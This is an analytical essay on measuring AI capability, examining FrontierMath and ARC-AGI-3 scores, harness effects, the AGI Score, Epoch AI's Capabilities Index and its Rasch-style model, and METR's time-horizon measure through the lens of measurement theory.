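The reply left some questions open. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues rescored partly trained models on two large multiple-choice exams, using the probability the model gave to the correct option and a standard measure of prediction error. Performance still began to improve only after the models' error at predicting text fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures of small models' output, all at the same point in training. It adds that Schaeffer and his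 co-authors allowed for some genuine jumps.

Measurement theory distinguishes two claims that the word "emergent" combines. The claim that an ability improved suddenly is about a rate, so it is meaningless on an ordinal scale. The claim that it stayed at chance until some point and then improved is meaningful even for ordinal scores, because no increasing transformation can make a flat stretch rise. Du and colleagues' finding is closer to the second claim. A finer measure might still show change where theirs was flat, because it would add new information about the models instead of rescaling the old scores. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, raises the question of whether an ability that is smooth on a finer measure should count as emergent at all.

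### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, with problems that can take a specialist days. In July 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.3%, according to *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025). By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. The model also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (Henry, 2026).

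The rise from 6.3% to 97.6% is very large, but the two scores come from different versions of the test. The first was 3 problems out of 48, and the second was 40 out of 41, after the June update corrected 12 of the tier's problems and removed 7. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records that in November 2025 the organisation let models use ten times as much text per problem, because more models were hitting the limit.

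Equal percentages can also come from solving different problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, one through its web app and one through Epoch AI's software. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved eight different problems across the two runs.

GPT-5.4's results show a gap between test skill and research ability. Given ten further tries at each problem, it solved 38% of Tier 4 at least once. The stronger GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the real unsolved problems in a separate Epoch collection, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. That gap has since begun to close, and OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a harder Epoch benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. All of them were unsolved as of August 2026,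 so an AI system that solved even one would surpass the human record on that test.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster, but how much they rose depends on the harness, the software that passes each game state to the model and returns the model's moves.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.5% | – |
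| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about three times as high |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In July, the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run that kept the reasoning and summarised older material when the record grew too long. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a uniform setup without company-specific settings makes comparisons fair.

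Both are right, but about different comparisons. A uniform harness is sensible for ranking models against each other. There is a better case for the adapted harness when measuring distance to human level, since human players remember what they were thinking a move ago. In September, Astra's remaining gap to 100% was 37 points in the standard harness and a tenth of a point in the adapted one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with its reasoning setting turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness, 34 points above its best result in the standard one. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed.

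The score also depends on how the levels are weighted. In a game with five levels, the levels count for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the score, so an agent that plays the first three perfectly and then gets stuck earns 40%. With equal weights it would earn 60%. ARC Prize Foundation chose these weights because the early levels are meant to be easy. Both weightings are reasonable, but under equal weights the agent would have covered 50% more of the distance to human level.

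### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 57%, which is the total over ten abilities worth up to 10 points each. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
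| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, credits this approach for fixing its list of abilities in advance, so a developer can't pass by counting only the abilities its system does well on. But it distinguishes the theory, which predates the argument about AGI, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the results.

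The equal weights are one of those decisions, and "halfway" depends on them. If each weight could range from 5% to 15%, with the total still 100%, GPT-5's score could be as low as 43.5% or as high as 70.5%. The low score comes from giving more weight to memory, vision and speed, and the high score from giving more to knowledge, language, mathematics, reasoning and hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues weight all ten abilities equally, which avoids favouring any of them but doesn't show that a point of speed equals a point of mathematics.

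GPT-5's score of 57 and GPT-4's score of 27 don't show that GPT-5 is twice as intelligent. GPT-4 got a zero for on-the-spot reasoning because it earned no points on the chosen tests, but people who used it in 2023 saw it reason to some extent. The knowledge score is capped at 10 points, so a system that knows far more than any educated adult scores the same as one that only matches an educated adult.

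### When a percentage is useful

Schools and employers constantly use percentage scores on tests, and the scores sort people into courses and jobs better than nothing would. People who defend benchmark percentages can cite this, but schools and employers mostly turn the scores into pass marks and rankings, which depend only on the order of the scores and not on the size of the gaps between them.

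A better defence of percentage scores relies on how the tasks were chosen. Suppose an accounting firm lists every task its staff did last year, draws 200 at random, and finds that an AI system can do 100 of them to the firm's standard. The firm can conclude that the system can do about half of its tasks, give or take 7 percentage points. This is a fraction of something the firm cares about, and no rescaling will change it, because the firm is counting tasks, not measuring the ability needed to do them.

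Even so, the system may not be halfway to replacing an accountant. The other half of the tasks might take 90% of the working hours, or be so much harder that AI needs another decade to do them. The percentage also applies only to last year's mix of work at that firm.

Few well-known benchmarks draw their tasks this way. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), designers usually choose text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in several hours and still do better than AI. Designers who do this pick tasks that current models fail, so models start near zero on a new benchmark, whatever they can do elsewhere. This is how GPT-5.6 could score 92.5% on one ARC test and 7.8% on its successor in the same month. Low starting scores help researchers tell the next models apart, but they are a poor guide to how far AI remains from human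 level.

Companies then choose which results to publish. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that press releases and company blog posts have replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main place where model builders compare their systems. They also found that the benchmarks in these publications work more as narrative devices than as measuring tools. A percentage from a well-sampled test can still be meaningful if the company also publishes the list of tasks, the scoring rule and the setup, because readers need these to know what the percentage refers to.

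## Ability indexes fitted across many benchmarks

An ability index combines results from many tests into one number per system, so it can cover a much longer period than a single benchmark. Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses mathematics developed for rating chess players and scoring school exams. If a one-point gain represents the same increase in ability anywhere on the scale, people can use the index to measure how far AI has come and whether progress is speeding up.

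### Ratings from wins and losses

In the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, each player i has a positive strength p_i, and the chance that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

The odds of winning are the chance of a win divided by the chance of a loss, which here equals p_i / p_j. If Ann's strength is 2 and Bob's is 1, Ann wins two games against Bob for every one she loses. Against any third player, her odds are twice his. Multiplying everyone's strength by ten does not change any prediction, and a strength of zero would mean losing every game. Strengths therefore form a ratio scale for the odds of winning.

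Game results can show that the formula is wrong. If Ann beats Bob at odds of 2 to 1 and Bob beats Carl at 3 to 1, the formula implies that Ann beats Carl at 6 to 1. Players whose styles beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, will not fit it.

Elo ratings, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, are logarithms of these strengths: R = 400 log₁₀ p, plus any constant. In terms of ratings, the formula is

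P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 120 points means about 2 to 1. Adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would change no prediction, so a player rated 3,000 is not twice as good as one rated 1,500. The LMArena leaderboard rates AI models in a similar way, using people's votes for the better of two answers.

Even a true ratio of odds is not a ratio of skill, because the odds between the same two players also depend on the length of the match. Suppose one tennis player has a 60% chance of winning each set against another, regardless of earlier sets. Her odds of winning are 1.5 to 1 in a one-set match, about 1.8 to 1 over the best of three sets, and about 2.2 to 1 over the best of five.

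The choice between strengths and ratings also changes how far a system has come toward human level, even though both scales predict exactly the same results. Suppose an early system is rated 1,000, the current best 1,400, and people 1,800. The current best is halfway to the human rating. But the three strengths are in the ratio 1 to 10 to 100, so by strength it has come only 9% of the way.

### Questions as opponents

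The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch applied the same idea to exams, with each question as the opponent. If a person has ability θ and a question has difficulty d, then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

The Rasch formula is the Elo formula in a different unit. An increase in ability of one Rasch unit multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7, and equals about 174 Elo points.

In Rasch's model, the stronger of two systems has the same advantage in odds on every question. Here system A's odds are always four times system B's:

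| Question | B's chance | A's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 5% | 17% |
| Hard | 20% | 50% |
| Medium | 50% | 80% |
| Easy | 80% | 94% |

The gap in percentage points varies from 12 to 30, but the gap in ability is always 1.39 units (the natural logarithm of 4). According to *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, by Perline, Wright and Wainer, Rasch called this property specific objectivity. It means researchers can compare two people regardless of which questions they use.

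The logarithm of the odds equals θ − d, which is the sum of ability and easiness. Additive conjoint measurement requires this kind of sum, so researchers can check whether a set of answers supports equal units. Perline and colleagues did this with data on 490 released prisoners. The data were nine yes-or-no facts about each prisoner, such as whether they had finished school, which the US parole board used to predict success on parole. They fitted Rasch's model, then ran a program that searches for the order-preserving transformation that comes closest to making the two factors additive. The two sets of "ability" estimates had a correlation of 0.997. But a more specific test showed that six of the nine items changed in difficulty depending on the prisoners' overall scores, so the data did not fully fit the model.

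Conjoint measurement does not require Rasch's curve specifically. Perline and colleagues point out that a curve based on the normal distribution also makes ability and easiness additive after a suitable transformation.

### What a discrimination parameter costs

Real tests differ in discrimination, which is how steeply success rises with ability. The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each test a slope a:

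P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

It fits more data than Rasch's model, but a given gap in ability no longer has the same effect on the odds everywhere. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
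| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A ten-point increase in ECI multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a model with an ECI of 140 but easier for a model at 150. This violates the independence condition of additive conjoint measurement, which requires the tests to have the same order of difficulty for every system.

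In Rasch's model, the number of correct answers contains all the information the test gives about ability. If questions have different slopes, two systems can get the same number right but receive different ability estimates, because a correct answer to a question with a steeper slope counts for more.

Researchers could keep the Rasch model's stronger property by using only benchmarks with equal slopes. They would then have a sound scale for the odds of correctly answering benchmark questions, but not necessarily for the capability people care about.

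### How Epoch AI builds its index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks, treating each one as if it were a single question. The work was a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and the ECI is its continually updated version. The formula is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The link function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the assumed curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into a score. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

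To get from a score to a gap, one runs the formula backwards:

C_m − D_b = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α_b

Suppose two models score 88% and 27% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The first is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, since ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2. The second is 1 unit below it, since ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1, so the models are 3 units apart. With ARC-AGI's slope, the same two scores would put them about 14 ECI points apart, and with WeirdML's slope about 37.

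Models that take several benchmarks connect the scales of those benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 27% on an easy benchmark, model B scores 88% on that benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and model C scores 88% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B is 3 units above A and C is 3 units above B, so C is 6 units above A even though A and C never took the same test.

Nobody knows the slopes or difficulties beforehand, so a computer estimates them together with the capabilities by finding the values that best explain the whole table of scores. The fit does not use release dates or computing power.

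The table of benchmark scores does not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does dividing them all by some number and multiplying every slope by it. Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, these values do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

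The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41. Gregory Lewis counted roughly 50 benchmarks and 200 models in August 2026. To qualify, a model now needs at least four scores that fall between 10% and 90% after adjustment for guessing and similar effects.

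Epoch AI now also reports a range of plausible values for each model. These ranges cover uncertainty within the formula, but not uncertainty about whether the formula has the right shape.

### How well it fits, and what Epoch AI claims

One number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their formula explained, on average, 81% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 40 results and 71% for those with more than 25. The resulting ranking of models also matches most users' experience, with GPT-5 above o3 and o3 above GPT-4.

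The spacing between scores matches people's experience less well. In a version of the fit that included older data, GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.6 times as large as the one before it, although many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that it seemed smaller because people saw many intermediate models, and that the early estimates rest on sparse data. Both explanations are plausible, but the mismatch means that popular impressions can't confirm the index's spacing.

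They also tested whether the index could detect a sudden acceleration. They simulated models whose capability rose by a fixed number of units a year and then twice as fast, generated benchmark scores for them, and fitted the index to those scores. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two or three months if all the models had sped up. But when they simulated progress with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in some conditions. They recommend using it to prompt further investigation. The simulation also assumed that capability has equal units, so it could not test whether real capability does.

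In its explanation of the index, Epoch AI claims that the units are equal, so that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 "should be equally 'impressive'" as a jump from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index, but that a change in the trend's slope indicates faster or slower progress.

In an earlier edition of its data, Epoch AI rated Meta's LLaMA-13B at about 101 and LLaMA-65B at about 112. The two models scored 21% and 54% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Epoch AI rated Claude Opus 4 at 138 and GPT-5 at 150, and they scored 5% and 27% on FrontierMath. Both gaps in rating are about 11 points. But the two pairs took different tests, so treating the gaps as equal depends on a chain of other models and benchmarks, with the same curve assumed at every link.

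A reader commenting on the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, argued that the index should track the pace of progress better than measures based on task length, because it uses more data from more varied tests. Such data should make the ranking of models more reliable, but it helps measure the distances between them only if it also provides evidence about the curve relating ability to benchmark scores.

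### The shape of the curve

The logistic curve stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 88% to 98% adds about 1.9 units of ability, while going from 45% to 55% adds only 0.4. If scores instead rose linearly from 0% to 100%, the two gains would be equal.

Ho and colleagues tried such a line, and it fitted their data about as well as the logistic curve. The line explained 86.8% of the variation and the logistic curve 86.4%, but two other statistical criteria slightly favoured the logistic curve. Suppose an early model scores 50% on a benchmark, a later one 88%, and people 98%. The later model has covered about half the distance from the early model to people on the logistic scale, and 79% of it on the straight-line scale.

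In a joint fit the difference would usually be smaller, because most models score in the middle range on at least one benchmark, where the logistic curve is nearly straight. Lewis, a critic of the index, considers the choice of curve a relatively minor issue for the broad trend, though it can change the gaps between particular models.

He is more doubtful of the assumption that all benchmarks have the same curve, only shifted or stretched. The logistic curve is symmetrical, so a rise from 20% to 50% always counts as much as a rise from 50% to 80%. But a benchmark's mix of questions can make its curve lopsided, and a slope parameter can't correct for this because it only makes the logistic curve wider or narrower.

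Researchers could drop the shared curve and assume only that a more capable system is at least as likely to succeed on every benchmark, as Mokken scaling does. This assumption is safer because each benchmark's curve can have any rising shape, but it establishes only the order of the systems, not the distances between them. Anyone could stretch one part of the capability scale, compress another, and redraw each benchmark's curve to match without changing any predicted score.

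Researchers could also assume that all benchmarks share one curve but let the data determine its shape, much as Perline and colleagues let a program search for the best transformation. With enough data, requiring one shape to fit every benchmark would narrow the range of possible spacings on the index, so its intervals are not purely a convention. But the current table of scores is too sparse to distinguish even a logistic curve from a straight line.

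Better data would not settle whether the scale should be additive or multiplicative, a choice every conjoint scale faces. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 is 38% of the way from GPT-3 to GPT-5. If we replace each capability C with e^C, the model's expected odds of success on WinoGrande, GPT-4 is 21% of the way. The formula can be rewritten in these units to predict exactly the same scores.

### The correlation with rank

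Lewis also checked how much the spacing matters by replacing each model's ECI value with its rank, which discards the intervals. The ranks correlated at about 0.97 with the original values, and the plot of progress over time looked much the same.

This shows that models are spread fairly evenly along the index, and that a plot's general upward trend does not depend much on the exact curve. But it does not show that the intervals are right, because rank is a poor measure of capability. If a company split one upgrade into ten small releases, the same final model would rise ten places instead of one.

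Two scales with a correlation of 0.97 can also show different distances and different acceleration. The numbers from 1 to 10, for example, have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares. Suppose a new system arrives each year and the systems score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Progress is steady, and the fifth system is 44% of the way from the first to the last. If we square the scores, the yearly gain grows from 3 points to 19, and the fifth system is only 24% of the way.

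### Benchmarks designed around current models

Benchmark designers pick tasks that current models fail, so the tests change as the models do. An index can account for this if it estimates each new benchmark's difficulty and slope correctly. An error in either can look like a change in the speed of progress.

In the example with models A, B and C, B was halfway between A and C because both benchmarks had a slope of 1. If the hard benchmark's slope were 0.5, the same scores would put C 6 units above B instead of 3, and B would be a third of the way from A to C. Estimating the slope requires scores from several models on both that benchmark and others, and the assumption that all the benchmarks share the same curve.

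Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, and he suspects this contributed to the index's apparent acceleration in 2024. The steeper slopes could be a real feature of the newer tests, which the formula would handle correctly. They could also appear because the newer tests give more weight to skills that recent models have, such as mathematics and coding, in which case the index would have gradually changed what it measures. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

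Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because these have few high scores. They also acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing the questions or answers.

Some checks supported the index's results. When random sets of benchmarks were left out, 100 times over, the estimated rate of progress was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, close to the main estimate of 0.55. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results AI companies publish than on benchmarks the companies ignore. That difference is less than three months of progress and could easily be chance, which is decent evidence against heavy gaming of particular tests. But the random sets all came from the same pool, so they would share any bias in what designers choose to test.

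Epoch AI refits the whole table when it adds data, so an old model's value can change without new results for that model. A claim that a model is some fraction of the way to a given level therefore needs to include the edition of the index.

### More than one kind of ability

A single number summarizes ability best if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything. This is roughly true of AI models, with exceptions. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a benchmark for identifying where photographs were taken. They cite an analysis by their Epoch AI colleague Greg Burnham, who found that two dimensions explained most of the variation in scores. The first was general ability. He called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

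In *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used separate scales for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. It did so partly because a single index could not represent human performance, since people find some tests easy that are hard for models. The four scales predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than a single scale did.

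But this version shows that the data can establish little about several abilities at once. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score. When the lab fitted the four scales without further assumptions, repeated runs gave different sets of scales. To make the runs agree, it had to assume an order among groups of people and favour solutions in which each new model in a family improves on the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed the groups of people differently.

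A strong general factor may also reflect something other than capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* analysed scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard and found that the dominant factor seemed to be largely a proxy for model size. Bigger models did better on most tests, so size alone could make the scores rise together.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which are more useful to someone who cares about one field. The general index depends on how much weight each field gets, so if designers produce many new coding benchmarks, a model that is especially good at coding will rise in the ranking.

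### The precedent of school tests

Schools face a similar problem when they measure how much children learn over several years. First-graders and fifth-graders can't usefully take the same exam, so test makers give neighbouring grades some questions in common and use them to link the results, which is called vertical scaling. Depending on the linking method, the gap between strong and weak pupils can appear to widen or narrow as they get older.

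Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, studied how much a trend in test scores can depend on the choice of scale. Earlier research had found that the gap in average reading scores between white and black children in the United States grew quickly in the first years of school. Using two large surveys, Bond and Lang looked for transformations that preserved the order of the scores but made this growth as small or as large as possible. They measured the gap in standard deviations, which reflect how widely scores vary within a grade.

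| Scale | First survey, kindergarten to third grade | Second survey, kindergarten to third grade |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.61 |
| Least growth | 0.46 to 0.51 | 0.24 to 0.06 |
| Most growth | 0.11 to 0.75 | 0.12 to 0.64 |
| Early scores best predict later ones | 0.50 to 0.73 | 0.24 to 0.19 |

Depending on the scale, the gap in the first survey could grow hardly at all or by more than 0.6 standard deviations, and in the second it could shrink. Bond and Lang admit that some of the extreme scales are implausible because they treat large groups of children as almost identical. But when they used a more reasonable rule, choosing the scale on which early scores best predict later ones, the gap grew in one survey and shrank in the other.

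The published scores in the first survey came from item response theory, like the ECI, and the test makers intended a given score to mean the same level of skill in every grade. About 95% of children starting kindergarten scored below the lowest score in third grade, so a transformation could reshape the lower and upper parts of the scale almost independently. An index that runs from GPT-3 to GPT-5 has the same weakness, because tests that separate early models are too easy for recent ones.

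Bond and Lang later tried to get equal units from outside the test by replacing each score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed (*The Black–White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, 2018). After correcting for measurement error, they found no racial component in how the Black–White gap changed over the first eight years of school.

Years of education are equal units, at least when counted as years, so the intervals no longer depend on an assumed curve. However, the scale now measures expected education rather than reading ability. Researchers could take the same approach with an AI index by tying it to an outcome that has its own units, such as working time or money. Ho and colleagues moved toward this by relating their capability scores to the length of tasks that models can complete.

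## Task length and money as units of capability

Minutes of working time have a true zero and equal units, so a measure of AI in minutes seems to avoid the problems of percentages and index points. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known such measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

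### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on a set of tasks. The version of the set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, drawn from RE-Bench (research problems in machine learning), HCAST (longer software tasks) and SWAA (very short ones, some lasting seconds). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. For most tasks, METR uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours.

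METR then runs each model about six times on every task and fits a curve:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The link function σ is the same logistic curve that the ECI uses. With natural logarithms, the formula makes the odds of success equal to (h/t)^β. Two models with a 50% horizon of one hour can therefore differ a great deal on other tasks:

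| Human time for the task | Success if β = 1 | Success if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 33% |

The first model has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and the second has one of under 4 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean it has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

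The human times are less reliable than the unit suggests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the tasks use an expert's estimate instead of a time measured from successful attempts. METR also leaves out failed attempts, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the times by the same factor doesn't change their ratios.

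### The top of the range

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 4 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 293 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals are wide because METR has few tasks long enough that the newest models usually fail them. If a model solves most of even the longest tasks, it doesn't fail half the time at any length in the data, so METR has to extrapolate the curve beyond its tasks. When it added Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that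 she did not take the figure of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 literally.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

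METR also tested the models' judgment. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon therefore leaves out some of the skills that researchers need.

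### Minutes or their logarithm

Task length in minutes is a ratio scale, so one model's time horizon can meaningfully be twice another's. The first model isn't necessarily twice as capable, because capability might rise in proportion to minutes, to their logarithm, or to neither.

Lewis, who also criticized the ECI, argues against measuring capability in minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the horizon rose from 293 to 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to minutes, that gain of 426 minutes was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. On the same assumption, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, compared with 1.6 times in Ho and colleagues' fit.

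Growth looks less dramatic on a logarithmic scale. The horizon doubled about 6.2 times from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, and about 1.3 times from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 was 40% of the way from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 in minutes, but 83% of the way in doublings.

Measurement error might explain part of the jump to Opus 4.6, since the same step on the 80% horizon was only 40% as large as all earlier progress. But Lewis points out that the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 exceeded all earlier progress on both horizons. Any quantity that more than doubles does this, and nobody finds it absurd when the quantity is money in a savings account. The example shows that minutes don't match what most people mean by capability, but it doesn't establish that the logarithm of minutes does.

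Lewis has two further arguments for the logarithm. The first is that a model's horizon doubles each time its raw score, the share of METR's tasks it completes, rises by about 6 percentage points. Steady gains in the score therefore appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

However, the 6 points reflect how METR chose its tasks. The tasks take from about one second to 30 hours, a range of nearly 17 doublings. If METR had spread them evenly over those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of the tasks. If it had spread them evenly over minutes instead, nearly all would take longer than an hour, and the score would rise roughly in line with minutes. The raw score doesn't show which scale is right, because its spacing depends on the mix of tasks.

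Second, he suggests that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability. Someone who knows the multiplication tables answers a multiplication question instantly, a child has to work it out, and a person without a mathematics degree might need weeks for one question from a doctoral exam. Psychologists often model response times this way, with differences in ability multiplying the time. METR's staff were about ten times faster than its contractors on tasks taken from maintaining METR's code. On this view, time horizons grow exponentially because people's working times grow exponentially with difficulty, and the models themselves may be improving steadily.

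This argument needs a measure of difficulty that does not come from human times. Nguyen and Fithian supplied one by estimating each task's difficulty from the successes and failures of 26 AI systems. They then estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, and found that it rose nearly in a straight line with the logarithm of time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On all 12 measures, their two models predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a version of METR's method did.

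Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. Once shifted and rescaled, these estimates almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's usual chart, which has a logarithmic axis, is therefore close to a chart of ability on the Rasch scale, where equal steps multiply the odds of success by the same factor.

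That is good evidence for the logarithm if one measures ability by the logarithm of the odds of success. But one could also measure ability by the odds themselves, as the Bradley-Terry model does for players' strengths. METR's formula makes the odds equal to (h/t)^β, so if β is 1 for every model, doubling the horizon doubles the odds on every task. If β is 0.5, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds by about 1.4. The test results fit both scales equally well, so choosing between them requires a reason from outside the tests.

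### Task length and paid work

Employers pay for labour by the hour, so someone who cares about economic value might say that a model that can do tasks twice as long is twice as useful, whatever its odds of success on a test.

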